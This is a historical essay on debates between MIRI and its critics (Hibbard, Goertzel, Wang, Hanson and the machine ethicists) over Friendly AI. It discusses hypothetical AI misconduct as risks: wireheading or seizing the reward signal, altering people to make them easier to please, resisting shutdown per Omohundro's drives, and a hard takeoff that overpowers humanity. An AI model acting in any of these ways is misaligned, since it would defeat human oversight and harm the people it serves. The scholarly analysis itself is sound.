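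Both men gave up earlier positions in June 2006. Hibbard repudiated hard-wired recognition, though he kept reinforcement learning and the goal of human happiness. When Hibbard remarked that Yudkowsky surely had not repudiated everything in *Creating Friendly AI*, Yudkowsky could not think of a positive proposal in it that he still considered correct, apart perhaps from a standard result about the value of information. The chapter kept the 2001 quotation but gained a footnote directing readers to both men's replies. Yudkowsky (2011) cited the same 2001 column again in *Complex Value Systems in Friendly AI*.

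### Collective volition

In December 2005, six months before the argument over smiley faces, Hibbard critiqued the institute's newer theory, CEV, in which an AI acts on what people would want if they knew more and thought better. He withdrew his complaint about undefined words but repeated the other three.

The essay on collective volition advised people not to fight over the design of AI. Hibbard took this to mean that the institute had to build AI before Google, IBM or the Department of Defense did, which he found hard to imagine. He expected the government to take over the project even if the institute succeeded. He cited George Davida, a Wisconsin professor who applied for a patent on an encryption device in 1977. Hibbard said the government had threatened Davida with prison if he continued or publicised the work.

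Hibbard then made what is probably the best point in his critique. He asked what would happen if the extrapolation found no collective wish. A prediction of what people would want is a probability distribution over many futures, and there may be no single volition that holds across all of them. In Yudkowsky's scheme the AI would then decline to act, which is a sensible precaution for that AI. But that would not stop someone else from building a different AI, and the institute had told its readers to stay out of the politics that might prevent this.

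Hibbard also argued that any intelligence makes predictions, so without its special talk of extrapolation, CEV resembled his own plan to learn what makes people happy and act for the long term. The important difference for him was that CEV seemed to compute a "final" answer in advance, whereas he wanted a continuing exchange between people and machine. He also found the essay inconsistent, because it mocked the idea of basing values on expressions of happiness yet relied on its own system to recognise human screams.

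His last objection was to the planned proof that an AI would keep its goal after rewriting itself. Gödel's incompleteness theorem shows that a consistent formal system rich enough for arithmetic contains true statements it cannot prove. Hibbard added the physicist Roger Penrose's disputed extension of the theorem, that a machine based on such a system must be less capable than people. The theorem alone is not enough to support the objection, because this particular claim could still be provable, and chip makers routinely prove useful things about their designs. But Hibbard was right to expect trouble from logic. By 2013 the institute itself was working on the Löbian obstacle, a related difficulty for programs that reason about their successors.

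### The dialogue of 2012

The tone had changed by April 2012, when Luke Muehlhauser invited Hibbard to a public exchange of letters. *Muehlhauser-Hibbard Dialogue on AGI* (2012) begins with six statements they both accepted, including that AGI was likely this century and that it posed risks to humanity's survival.

Hibbard and Muehlhauser disagreed about which danger was greater. Hibbard worried less about an AI that failed to learn human values than about one that accurately knew the values of its "wealthy and powerful human masters" and dominated everyone else for their benefit. He argued that a machine intelligent enough to threaten humanity would be intelligent enough to learn what people value. Muehlhauser replied that "capability does not imply motivation", which is also the point of the smiling-faces example.

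Hibbard then argued more narrowly that even if there is no perfect way to combine everyone's values into a utility function, a broad range of imperfect ways should rule out human extinction, because every reasonable person rates it as maximally bad. Muehlhauser objected that most people believe in fates worse than death, and that many think human extinction would be better than the status quo if it caused little suffering. He cited the philosopher David Benatar's *Better Never to Have Been*. He also asked what an AI should count as human, and whether that would include, for example, someone with a heavily enhanced brain or a mind copied into a computer. Hibbard changed "maximally" bad to "nearly maximal" badness and a "broad range" of solutions to a range, but he did not think Benatar's view represented human values.

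The narrower argument is plausible, since almost any fair summary of what people want would weigh heavily against killing them all. But it depends on programmers being able to give the machine such a summary as its goal. When Muehlhauser pressed Hibbard on why he was less worried, Hibbard attributed this to different intuitions and said he would publish a proof if he had one. One reader commented that the two had talked past each other, because Hibbard was right that a machine could learn human values and the hard part was making it act on them.

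Muehlhauser conceded more on politics than Yudkowsky had in 2003. He called the political problem very hard and was unsure whether the technical one was harder. He suggested getting governments to treat machine superintelligence as a weapon of mass destruction, though he feared this might start an arms race. But he doubted the public could make wise decisions about such a complicated issue, and he would not rank selfish owners as a greater danger than well-meaning builders who ignored unintended consequences.

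### From critic to research associate

By then Hibbard was working on the technical problem himself. A reinforcement learner in the usual narrow sense picks actions to maximise the total reward it expects to receive,

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\right]$$

where $r_t$ is the reward signal at time $t$ and $\gamma$, a number below 1, makes later rewards count for less. A capable enough learner does best by seizing control of the signal, which researchers call "wireheading". In a journal paper of May 2012, Hibbard instead calculated utility from the agent's own learned model of the world. Feeding itself false observations would then gain the agent nothing, because its model would show that the world outside had not improved. Muehlhauser and Helm, in *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, cited Hibbard's 2012 work together with Daniel Dewey's for the kind of goal system they had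 in mind, one that values states of affairs. That was a very different use of Hibbard from the quotation in Yudkowsky's chapter.

In September 2012, Hibbard went further and acknowledged in *The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column* (Hibbard, 2012) that an AI built on his original idea would alter people to make them easier to satisfy. He credited Marcus Hutter and Dewey with describing the general problem, and declared the smiley-face argument "moot". He still thought Yudkowsky's example was wrong. Yet the error he admitted closely resembles the euphoric drug example that Yudkowsky had raised in 2003, since in both cases the machine meets its standard by changing the people it is supposed to serve.

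Hibbard records in *The Reductionist Apocalypse*, a dated list of his writings, that he became a research associate of the institute in December 2012. That month his paper *Avoiding Unintended AI Behaviors* won the institute's Turing Prize for the best safety paper at that year's AGI conferences. The publication list of his project at SSEC includes a 2014 article he wrote with Muehlhauser in *Communications of the ACM*, a leading computing magazine.

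Hibbard's book, *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, appeared as a draft that November. Its first full edition (Hibbard, 2015) listed MIRI as one of his two affiliations and credited Yudkowsky's 2001 treatise, which he had attacked in 2003, with being "at the forefront" of warnings about machines that follow simple instructions too well. To correct the error of 2001, the book proposed that the AI judge later outcomes by the values of the people it started with. The AI would then gain little by altering people to make them easier to please.

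Hibbard had changed only some of his views. He still wanted machines to learn human values statistically, and because he thought it difficult to prove that an AI would behave ethically, he proposed estimating the chance of failure and minimizing it. The book's chapter on politics argues that the developers of advanced AI represent the interests of all future humans and should be open about what they are doing. Hibbard no longer bases his political argument on inspectors and chip controls.

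## Objections from AGI researchers and from Robin Hanson

By their own accounts, most people who were trying to build AGI rejected the institute's conclusion. They had little reason to call its subject science fiction, since many of them expected machines smarter than people within a few decades, and some had argued with Yudkowsky for years. Ben Goertzel, who founded the AGI conference series, and Pei Wang of Temple University, who edited the *Journal of Artificial General Intelligence*, explained their objections most fully. Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University who shared a blog with Yudkowsky, objected to the institute's argument on different grounds.

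Goertzel and Hanson were both sympathetic to transhumanism, so distaste for it can't explain why they disagreed with the Singularity Institute. Goertzel chaired the transhumanist organisation Humanity+ and hoped to become "a transhuman superbeing". Hanson urged his readers to have their bodies frozen at death so that someone might later revive them.

### Goertzel's "Scary Idea"

In 2008 the institute and Goertzel's company, Novamente, provided the first funding for OpenCog, his open-source AGI project, and he took the title of Director of Research at the institute. He later said that he never directed any research there except OpenCog, so Nilsson's history greatly overstated the title's importance. After Michael Vassar took over the institute, it lost interest in OpenCog, and Goertzel then gave up the title but stayed on as an adviser.

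In the autumn of 2010, a blog post about Goertzel's project drew hostile comments from people whom the institute had influenced. One told him that going ahead without being 100% sure of safety was "committing the Holocaust". Goertzel (2010) replied in *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)*. The "Scary Idea" is that anyone who moves towards advanced AGI without a "provably non-dangerous" design is highly likely to cause human extinction. Goertzel agreed that AGI could wipe out humanity in the worst case, but disputed that this was "highly likely" without such a design.

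He had at least skimmed everything Yudkowsky had written on the subject and had found no clear argument for the claim, so he put one together from what he had read and heard:

1. A mind picked at random from all possible minds would very probably not be friendly to humans.
2. Human values are complex and fragile, so an AGI with roughly human values would probably soon drift into something with little respect for them.
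3. Once AGI reaches a certain level, a hard takeoff is fairly likely, and people would have little hope of stopping it.
4. A hard takeoff that does not start from a provably friendly design will very probably produce a machine that does not respect people's right to exist.

Goertzel thought the conclusion made sense if one accepted the premises. He found the first reasonably plausible, although he suspected that great intelligence might bring a sense of connection with other minds. He doubted the other three. He wrote that human values had kept changing through history and seemed fairly robust. But those changes all happened in human brains, so they are weak evidence about how human values would hold up in another kind of mind.

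His doubts about the third and fourth steps do more damage. Let $h$ be the chance that an AGI without a proof has a hard takeoff, and $b$ the chance that such a takeoff ends in extinction. The argument then gives a probability of

$$h \times b$$

The product of the two probabilities can reach 95% only if each is at least 95%. If each is 50%, the product is 25%, which would still be a terrible risk but is far from "almost sure". Goertzel gave no figures. He thought a hard takeoff was possible but very unlikely before an AGI had obviously shown the intelligence of a very bright human, and he had no strong sense of how such a takeoff would turn out.

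Goertzel's plan depended on having that warning. Researchers would build early systems such as artificial toddlers and robot maids, study their ethics and thinking, and develop a theory from the results. Humanity could then decide whether to go on, pause, or build an "AGI Nanny" to watch over the world. Like Hibbard, he worried more about malicious people getting hold of such systems. The plan assumes that what researchers learn from a weak machine will hold for a strong one. Goertzel's essay does not answer Yudkowsky's earlier argument that a machine may behave well only because it is weak.

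LessWrong readers argued over Goertzel's suggestion that intelligence might bring kindness. One reader thought a very intelligent machine would see that it could gain more from long-term cooperation with people than from destroying them. Another cited comparative advantage, the economic principle that even someone who is better at everything can gain by trading with people who are less able. The best reply was that this principle shows only that trading with a weak partner is better than ignoring them. It doesn't rule out a third option, open to a machine that could take people apart and use the material for something more productive.

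### What Muehlhauser conceded

Muehlhauser took up the essay in a public exchange with Goertzel in early 2012. Much of *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1* (Muehlhauser and Goertzel, 2012) is about whether probability theory is the right standard for reasoning. They came closer to the institute's argument when Goertzel said that turning every molecule in the universe into an image of Mickey Mouse was a "stupid" goal, out of harmony with the cosmos. Muehlhauser asked whether a machine with that goal would ever decide to change it, and thought it wouldn't, for the reasons Omohundro had given.

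Goertzel's talk of the cosmos is too vague to assess, but he also made a more definite argument that pursuing explicit goals takes a lot of computation. A real intelligent system might therefore run partly on processes that no stated goal controls, and might drift away from some goals as it interacts with the world. He admitted that he had no rigorous argument for this, and said the institute had none for the opposite view either, although it paid people to write. This is a fair objection to Omohundro, whose theorem describes a perfectly coherent agent. But it offers little comfort, since a machine that drifts away from a harmful goal might still not come to care about people.

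Goertzel also said that Omohundro's drives would appear only if separate AIs were competing for resources. That seems to be a misreading, because Omohundro's chess robot would resist being unplugged even if it were the only AI in the world.

Goertzel mainly complained that some of the institute's core positions seemed almost certainly wrong, and that he couldn't discuss them rationally until somebody wrote down a clear argument for them. He also found that people at the institute claimed far more in conversation than in print. In 2010, Anna Salamon, one of its researchers, gave a guest lecture to his class at Rutgers University. As he remembered it, she told the students that a superhuman AGI built without an explicit theory of friendliness was almost sure to destroy humanity. When he asked why, she said that a mind picked at random would almost certainly be unfriendly. He answered that nobody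 was proposing to build a random mind. He planned to give an AGI a friendly-looking goal system and a roughly human-like design, and then raise it carefully. She fell back on saying that the risk was not zero and that it was better to be safe than sorry. He reported similar exchanges with Yudkowsky, Vassar and others.

Goertzel was right about random minds, because engineers don't choose designs at random. The institute had a better argument available, that a design can come close to what its makers want and still miss, as in Yudkowsky's example of the smiling faces. That argument supports the claim that this could easily go wrong, but it isn't strong enough to support "almost sure".

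He asked the institute to do one of three things in public: give up the Scary Idea, present a rigorous argument for it, or admit that it was an intuition. The argument did not have to be mathematical, and he suggested Chalmers's recent philosophical paper on the singularity as a model. Muehlhauser said that the lack of such a paper frustrated him too, and that Bostrom and Yudkowsky could have written one ten years earlier. He said that the Scary Idea was a common view at the institute, but that nobody had published a clear, formal argument for it that satisfied him. He planned to work through the arguments and then write up the case for whatever he ended up believing.

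Muehlhauser had every reason to defend the institute's record, so this admission is strong evidence that academics who declined to accept the Scary Idea before 2012 had no finished case for it to consider. Muehlhauser offered Goertzel a paper he had written with Salamon as the institute's latest statement. It claimed only that an uncontrolled intelligence explosion *could* destroy everything people value, which Goertzel found almost obvious.

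Less than three weeks later, a LessWrong member posted *[draft] Concepts are Difficult, and Unfriendliness is the Default*, which quotes Goertzel's remarks about random minds and tries to supply the missing argument. Its author said it was informal and needed many more references.

### Pei Wang's case for education

Wang disagreed with Muehlhauser about what sort of thing an AGI would be. In *Muehlhauser-Wang Dialogue* (Muehlhauser and Wang, 2012), an exchange of letters from that April, he accepted that AGI could threaten humanity's survival and that making it turn out well would take careful effort. But he defined intelligence as the ability to adapt with insufficient knowledge and resources. By this definition AIXI, the ideal learner with unlimited computing power, is not intelligent, and he thought that conclusions about systems like it were of little use for understanding the AGI that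 someone would actually build.

From this definition he argued against designing an AI to be friendly. An adaptive system derives new goals from its initial ones, using its beliefs about how to reach them. Because those beliefs come from experience and are often incomplete or wrong, the derived goals need not follow logically from the original ones, and can conflict with them or crowd them out. The designer chooses the starting point but can't control everything that happens to the system afterwards. Making an AGI friendly therefore depends mainly on educating it, as with a child, and no parent can ensure in advance that a baby will never become a criminal. Even a well-meaning system could do harm in a new situation through ignorance.

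Muehlhauser replied with Bostrom's distinction between final goals, which an agent wants for their own sake, and instrumental goals, which it adopts as means to other ends. He agreed that experience would change an AGI's instrumental goals, but he expected an advanced AGI to protect its final goals, much as Omohundro had argued. If a superintelligent machine's only final goal were to finish the game Super Mario Bros within 30 minutes, one could be fairly confident that it would do so, even if one could not predict how.

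That reply answers less of Wang's objection than Muehlhauser seems to have thought. It applies only to an agent that has final goals and keeps them separate from what it learns, and Wang doubted that an adaptive system would work that way. Wang could not get access to Bostrom's paper and reasonably guessed that it made additional assumptions.

Even if Wang was right, most of the danger would remain. One reader pointed out that people are bad at raising children, and said that raising a much stranger and more powerful mind sounded like a very bad idea. The reader argued that Wang had given a reason to doubt that safety research would succeed, but no reason to keep building AGI. Another reader objected that most children grow up to be average people and few become Genghis Khan. Someone then asked how dangerous an average person with superhuman power would be.

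Education also depends on design more than Wang allowed. Children learn kindness from a few examples partly because they are born disposed to interpret them roughly as their parents intend. Somebody would have to give a machine a similar disposition, which was the problem Yudkowsky and Hibbard had been arguing about. Muehlhauser said he couldn't tell whether he and Wang disagreed here, since the approach he favoured also had the AI learn human values.

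Wang and Muehlhauser disagreed about the order of research. Muehlhauser and Salamon had recommended slowing down work on AI capabilities and speeding up work on safety. Wang thought nobody had the evidence to ask other researchers to slow down, and that people who didn't know how to build an AGI couldn't know how to make one safe. He expected to learn most of what mattered by interacting with "baby AGIs". Muehlhauser asked whether Wang would say the same about experiments to make bird flu deadlier. He also listed problems that didn't have to wait, such as finding out what people want in a form that a machine could use. Wang's argument is much stronger against a detailed theory of how an AGI should keep its goals than against that sort of groundwork, because such a theory could easily assume the wrong kind of machine.

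Most AGI researchers did not accept Yudkowsky's approach, Wang wrote, but "have not bothered to criticize it" because it had serious conceptual problems. This is only one person's account, but Wang edited the field's journal and was in a good position to know. It is rare direct testimony that some researchers knew of Friendly AI and thought it not worth answering. Muehlhauser agreed that the approach had serious conceptual problems and said that Friendly AI "looks impossible right now". He wanted to work on it anyway because it might be the only way to secure a good future.

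Wang had not closely examined the argument he was answering. He had missed Bostrom's paper and had no time to review the institute's paper on machine ethics in detail, so he replied to its main suggestion instead. After two weeks he ended the exchange, saying it would not be efficient for them to try to convince each other.

The institute had not always tried to win these researchers over either. In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, Yudkowsky recalled arguing with "AGI wannabes". After he had more or less persuaded one of them that Friendly AI mattered and that finding the right fitness measure for an evolutionary algorithm would not be enough, the man lamented that he had almost destroyed the world.

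### Could anyone prove an AI friendly?

Goertzel, Wang and others who expected AGI attacked the demand for proof that an AI would be friendly. When Kruel asked his interviewees whether AI should be provably friendly before anyone built it, Wang compared this to asking the Wright brothers to prove aeroplanes safe before building one. He said that only mathematical conclusions can be proved, and that how a machine will behave in the world is an empirical question. J. Storrs Hall, who had written a book on giving machines a conscience, said it was like allowing no baby to be born without a proof from its DNA that it would never sin.

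A LessWrong reader suggested that a DNA test showing someone is not a sociopath would be a fairer comparison than Hall's. The institute had asked for something closer to this, since it hoped for a proof about what an AI is trying to do. Hall's comparison is a stronger objection to a guarantee of good conduct than to a guarantee about aims. Programmers can also write a program and its proof together, whereas nobody designed DNA to be easy to check.

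Wang's point about empirical questions also needs qualifying. Engineers can prove that a program will do something if the hardware works as described, and the proof is useful as long as the hardware does work that way. Goertzel understood "provably" in roughly this sense, and raised more specific objections. He argued that physicists might revise the laws the proof relied on, and that "Friendliness" was too hazy to turn into the precise goal a proof would need. He also suspected that any system with high intelligence and realistic computing power would be somewhat unpredictable.

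Goertzel had tried to design a provably safe AGI himself. *Chinese Parent Theorem* (Goertzel 2010) describes GOLEM, a design intended to keep its initial goals while it rewrote itself and became too clever for its makers to understand. He thought it was a possible path to provable safety, and closer to it than anything the institute had published, but it needed far too much computing power to build.

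There was a practical reason for wanting something as strong as proof. Suppose an AI rewrites itself $n$ times, and each rewrite has an independent chance $p$ of damaging its goals. The chance that the goals survive is

$$(1-p)^n$$

With $p$ at one in a million, a million rewrites leave a 37% chance of survival, and ten million leave about one in 22,000. Testing each version and finding it probably fine would therefore not be enough. One defender on LessWrong said that the point of Friendly AI was to avoid an independent risk at each rewrite, and that describing its goal as perfect safety was a caricature. But the calculation assumes many rewrites with separate risks, and someone who expected a few slow revisions under human supervision would have less need for proof.

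Some of the institute's sympathisers also had doubts. *Evaluating the feasibility of SI's plan*, a LessWrong post, warned that a proof of friendliness might contain a mistake, and that any AGI that could run on real computers would have to differ greatly from the mathematical ideal described in the proof.

Shane Legg tried to prove that provable friendliness was impossible. *On the possible futility of Friendly AI research*, a 2016 blog post, says that he had sketched such a proof about ten years earlier but that it turned out not to be solid. In his doctoral thesis, he did prove that very powerful prediction algorithms must be complex, and that mathematical analysis cannot discover them. A commenter on the blog post observed that this leaves room for proofs of the form "if this AGI is powerful, then it is safe", which assume the AGI's power. Despite his doubts about proof, Legg was still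 worried about the danger. *Halloween nightmare scenario, early 2020's* (Wood, 2009) reports that he ended an October 2009 talk on machine superintelligence with a slide headed "the Halloween Scenario".

Yudkowsky argued that claims of impossibility cover every design anyone will ever think of, so a single working example would refute them. Yampolskiy (2020) quotes this argument in *On Controllability of Artificial Intelligence* and agrees that the problem deserves study first. He then concludes that full control is impossible and that safer AI is the most anyone can hope for. One of his epigraphs quotes a young Yudkowsky insisting, "You can't prove an AI correct."

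Newer theorems give the sceptics more support. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) proves that no algorithm can certify the safety of a highly expressive AGI infallibly, completely and tractably. One of the results it uses is Rice's theorem, which implies that no procedure can correctly decide, for every program, whether it behaves in a given way. That rules out a general test that could determine whether any AGI built by someone else is safe. Rice's theorem does not rule out what the institute hoped to do, which was to write one particular program together with a proof of its safety.

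*Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) showed that a system that is both safe and trusted cannot be an AGI, but it defined "safe" as never making a false claim and AGI as always matching or exceeding human ability. A machine could make occasional mistakes and still be Friendly in Yudkowsky's sense, so the result has less bearing on the dispute than the paper's title suggests.

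The critics had good reason to doubt that anyone would produce the proof. That doesn't mean an AGI without one would be safe, and Goertzel, Wang and Legg did not claim it would.

### The debate with Robin Hanson

Hanson focused on takeoff, the least secure step of the institute's argument. He and Yudkowsky debated it on their shared blog, *Overcoming Bias*, mostly in November and December 2008. Their posts make up most of *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013), an e-book that MIRI published. "Foom" was their word for a hard takeoff.

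Hanson and Yudkowsky both thought that machine intelligence would more likely than not arrive within a century, that its impact would be almost unprecedented, and that some people should be working on how to make it friendly. They disagreed most about the chance that a single hand-written AI would go suddenly and without warning from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. Hanson put that chance below 1% and thought Yudkowsky put it above 10%.

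Hanson's evidence came from the history of growth. He counted four times when growth had sped up sharply, with the arrival of animal brains about 600 million years ago, humans about 2 million years ago, farming about 10,000 years ago and industry about 200 years ago. If the pattern held, another speedup was due within about a century, after which the economy would double every week to month. He put the chance that the pattern would not continue at between a quarter and a half. An economy that doubles every month grows about 4,000-fold in a year, so Hanson was predicting rapid change, but he disagreed with Yudkowsky over who would share in it.

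Hanson imagined a company called UberTool to show why he expected many people to share the gains. The company had found tools that were good for improving one another, and it planned to improve them in secret until it could suddenly take over most industries. He asked what it would take to convince an investor that the plan had even a tiny chance of working.

The closest real case Hanson knew of a small group placed to gain a runaway lead was Douglas Engelbart's team. Engelbart saw in 1962 that computers could help people build better computer tools, and in 1968 his team showed a thousand computer professionals the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. Yet he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team dispersed. Hanson concluded that useful tools need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users. He also thought leaked ideas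 were the main reason farming and industry had left a smaller gap between winners and losers than earlier transitions had, and he expected leaks to keep any one AI project from getting far ahead.

Yudkowsky answered that past growth was the wrong guide because the process producing the improvements had stayed much the same. Natural selection produced cats and butterflies, but these hardly ever changed how natural selection worked. People produced science and technology, but with the same brains as the first farmers. An AI that could rewrite its own code would improve its own ability to make improvements. Engelbart's tools never did that, so Yudkowsky considered his failure weak evidence. He also answered the objection that each improvement might be much harder than the last, arguing that evolution had got from earlier hominids to humans under roughly constant pressure, without needing exponentially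 more time for each step.

He also argued that progress should speed up if better-designed minds running a million times faster took over from the human engineers who produced Moore's law, the steady growth in computing power. He said his theory was too loose to predict how much faster it would be.

Yudkowsky's points about fast thought, hominid evolution and self-improvement are a good reason not to extend Hanson's curves with much confidence, but a weaker reason to expect one machine to take over. Fast thought does not make experiments run faster, and Hall told Kruel that data and resources limit much of science more than intelligence does. The history of hominids stops at the human level, so it can't show how hard the steps above that level are. Several projects could also have fast, self-improving machines, so Yudkowsky needed the further premise that an AI's improvements would feed back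 on themselves faster than its rivals could copy them.

Hanson asked for a test of Yudkowsky's theory. He read it as ranking innovations by how deeply they changed the process of improvement. On that reading, natural selection and human culture should have brought the largest jumps in growth, followed by cells, sex, writing and science, and then everything else. He then began comparing this prediction with the fossil record. Farming and industry are awkward for this ranking, because Hanson listed both as great accelerations and neither changed the brain. Yudkowsky thought farming did not belong on the list.

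The debate stalled because Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed about what counted as evidence. Hanson trusted concepts that many economists had tested on many cases, and thought Yudkowsky had to show that his new ones deserved the same trust. Yudkowsky thought that concepts drawn from human economies would fail once the minds running the economy were no longer human. No past event could settle this, because there was no precedent for a machine that redesigned itself. When Hanson listed what makes some competitors pull far ahead of others, Yudkowsky accepted every item and proposed adding "recursivity", the speed at which a competitor's output becomes an input to its own improvement. Hanson wasn't sure he understood the term, and did not see why AIs would have more of this kind of advantage than human teams with tools. Yudkowsky wrote that their approaches were so different that each found it easier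 to believe the other was plainly wrong than to trust the other's rationality.

Even a close colleague like Hanson could misread the institute's vocabulary. In one post he used "unfriendly" for an innovation that lets one competitor dominate the rest. Yudkowsky objected that the word referred to a machine's values and behaviour, and that a very powerful machine could be perfectly Friendly. He also questioned whether Hanson knew his position at all. Hanson reworded the sentence.

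Late in the debate, Hanson and Yudkowsky discussed Yudkowsky's plans for the AI's goals. Hanson warned that many people would see an attempt to build an AI that took over the world as an act of war, even if its makers meant it to be fair. He was an academic who had read a great deal of Yudkowsky's writing and rejected its least secure step. He thought the scenario unlikely but approved of Yudkowsky working on such plans. He objected that if too many people overestimated the scenario's chances, other important possibilities would get less attention.

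In a 2013 Econlib post written when the e-book came out, another economist sided with Hanson, assuming superintelligence arrived at all, but was surprised that Hanson had granted it was plausible. The same year, Yudkowsky devoted a section of his report on the returns to cognitive reinvestment to local and distributed intelligence explosions. In September 2019, Hanson still said in AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* that it was the wrong time to put a lot of effort into AI risk, because people would know more about the problem later.

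## Philosophers and machine ethicists

Goertzel and Hanson had argued with people at the institute for years. Most philosophers and machine ethicists had never met anyone there, although they were also asking how to make machines act well. Between 2009 and 2012, a number of them published on the institute's subject. Much of this work was about consciousness or whether AI is possible, and only some was about the danger of AI.

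### Wallach and Allen's two communities

Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen had complained that nobody from machine ethics was at the AAAI panel's Asilomar meeting. Critics similarly complained that their book *Moral Machines* (Oxford University Press, 2009) had not given Friendly AI the attention it deserved. The book is about building "artificial moral agents", machines that take moral considerations into account when they act.

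Wallach and Allen answered in a later chapter for *Robot Ethics*, an MIT Press collection. They wrote that two separate groups were working on robot safety, machine ethicists and "singularitarians", and named the institute as the example of the second. The groups had formed around different expectations for the next twenty to fifty years. Most computer scientists were still struggling with basic problems, while the singularitarians expected human-like and superhuman machines soon.

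They thought two of the institute's projects might help machine ethics: mathematical models for predicting how AI would develop, and Yudkowsky's work on goal systems that stay stable. If either succeeded, they wrote, its value would be apparent, but they asked whether anyone would manage it and which other technologies would have to come first. They took the same view of machine learning, which everyone agreed could help machines acquire moral skills, but they thought it speculative to discuss such uses before the techniques existed. They ended by encouraging the two communities to collaborate.

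The reply is friendly and does not cite transhumanism or the institute's lack of academic standing as a reason for the omission. But it treats Friendly AI as a component that might one day be useful in a moral robot. The institute's main claim was that somebody has to solve the problem of goals before machines become powerful. Anyone who accepts that claim can't put the problem off until it is clear which technologies arrive first. Wallach and Allen did not argue against the claim, though waiting is reasonable if superhuman machines are very far off. They therefore disagreed with the institute largely about timing, as did the researchers who told Kruel it was too early to worry.

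The LessWrong member who posted the passage thought it had little substance. One reader sided with Wallach and Allen, writing that the AGIs people are able to build might not maximise a utility function at all, or that a morality that suits humans might exist only in a fuzzy form that nobody can state mathematically. Either possibility would undermine a theory of stable goals.

Allen was more sceptical when he wrote alone. In *The Future of Moral Machines*, an essay for *The New York Times*, Allen (2011) said that "Singularitarians assume a lot", beginning with the idea that intelligence is basically computation. The optimists among them also believed that superhuman machines would be friendly. He put "friendly A.I." in quotation marks and thought it would take considerable scientific progress. Yudkowsky would have agreed about the progress, but a newspaper reader could easily have taken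 the phrase as a name for optimism about machines, which is nearly the opposite of what Yudkowsky meant.

Allen wrote that many of his colleagues considered the idea of moral machines "a kind of joke", because machines do only what people tell them to do. Some academics laughed at machine ethics even though it had university posts and a book from a leading academic press, so the subject alone was enough to put them off, without any association with transhumanism.

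The moral philosopher Jonathan Dancy raised a deeper objection in an online reply to Allen. Allen had written about machines that follow moral principles, but Dancy thought good judgement doesn't consist in following principles. For example, he argued that no set of general criteria settles whether behaviour was negligent, yet people who understand the concept can tell case by case. A small difference between two situations can change what someone ought to do. Dancy suggested that a network might learn from past cases under guidance, as children do, and that engineers could then copy the result directly into other machines. Allen agreed with most of this but still thought rules of thumb were useful. He said it would take "a much more detailed case about the potential risks" to persuade him not to attempt even limited moral machines.

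The exchange bears on the institute's solution but not on the danger the institute warned of, since neither man mentioned a machine strong enough to resist correction. If Dancy is right, nobody can write human values down as a precise goal, and it is unclear what a proof of friendliness would prove. But Yudkowsky's objection to Hibbard also applies to Dancy's own suggestion, because a machine can learn from a set of examples and still generalise from them in a way its teachers never intended.

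Steve Torrance, another writer on machine ethics, was more welcoming. In 2012 he wrote that the singularity literature "perhaps does a service" by pointing out how intelligent and independent machines might become, especially once AI helps to design AI. He concluded that work in machine ethics to ensure "friendly AI" was all the more urgent, and cited Yudkowsky's 2001 treatise and 2008 chapter. The rest of the passage would read the same without the two references, so by that test he made little use of them. But Torrance adopted the institute's view of what was urgent, which Wallach and Allen had not.

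### What the institute had read

The institute also neglected the machine ethicists. In March 2011, while discussing his proposal that the institute publish in journals, Muehlhauser complained that it was not engaging with them at all. "I don't get the impression someone like Yudkowsky has even read these papers," he wrote, let alone explained why their proposals would fail. He conceded that most of the literature was not very useful, but said this was true of almost any subject, and that one searches a literature for the few valuable papers.

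One LessWrong reader then went through some of the papers Muehlhauser had recommended. The first proposed a machine that would act only on rules it could consistently want everyone to follow, an idea from the philosopher Immanuel Kant. The reader asked what would stop a robot from adopting the rule "I, a robot, will kill all humans", since it might generalise this to "other robots will also kill all humans", which would only help it. Another paper, by Allen, proposed a moral Turing test, which a machine passes if people can't distinguish its answers to moral questions from a human's. The reader pointed out that a superintelligence whose goal was to turn the universe into paperclips would pass too, if passing made people lower their guard. A third paper described a care robot whose goal was its owner's health. The reader thought this might work for a robot with a short list of possible actions,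 such as turning on the stove.

These are good objections, especially the second, but they were made quickly. The reader judged the field after reading "as many papers as I have time to before dinner", and Muehlhauser worried that the community might be missing something because its responses were "so quick and dirty". Another reader thought machine ethics addressed the reasonable problem of making robots behave well, which only looked like the problem of Friendly AI. That may be right, but the institute had yet to make that argument in machine ethicists' own publications.

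In a book chapter called "The Singularity and Machine Ethics", which the institute also issued as *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, Muehlhauser and Louie Helm argued that human values are too complicated to write down directly. They asked readers to imagine a "Golem Genie", a hugely powerful being, neither kind nor malicious, that carries out literally whatever moral theory people give it. They then considered the theories that a machine ethicist might want to program. If told to maximise pleasure, for instance, the genie might fill the universe with tiny digital minds that feel nothing but pleasure. To support their claim about human values, they drew on moral psychology, research on motivation and neuroeconomics (the study of how brains make choices). They recommended "ideal preference" theories, such as coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), which define what is good by what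 people would want under better conditions.

When Muehlhauser posted the *Draft of Muehlhauser & Helm, ‘The Singularity and Machine Ethics’* on LessWrong, one supporter felt "a strange sense of calm" and thought the institute now had a realistic chance of interesting mainstream academics. Others noticed that the draft covered the problem at length, included very little on what a solution would look like, and ended without reaching a conclusion. A machine ethicist could have accepted all of the chapter's objections to simple moral theories and still not known what to build.

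### Keiper and Schulman against Friendly AI

Two writers who were not university researchers also accused Friendly AI theorists of not reading earlier work, and did so more harshly. In *The Problem with 'Friendly' Artificial Intelligence*, published in *The New Atlantis*, a journal about technology and society, Adam Keiper and Ari Schulman (2011) called the theorists' apparent ignorance of "over two millennia of serious ethical inquiry" astonishing.

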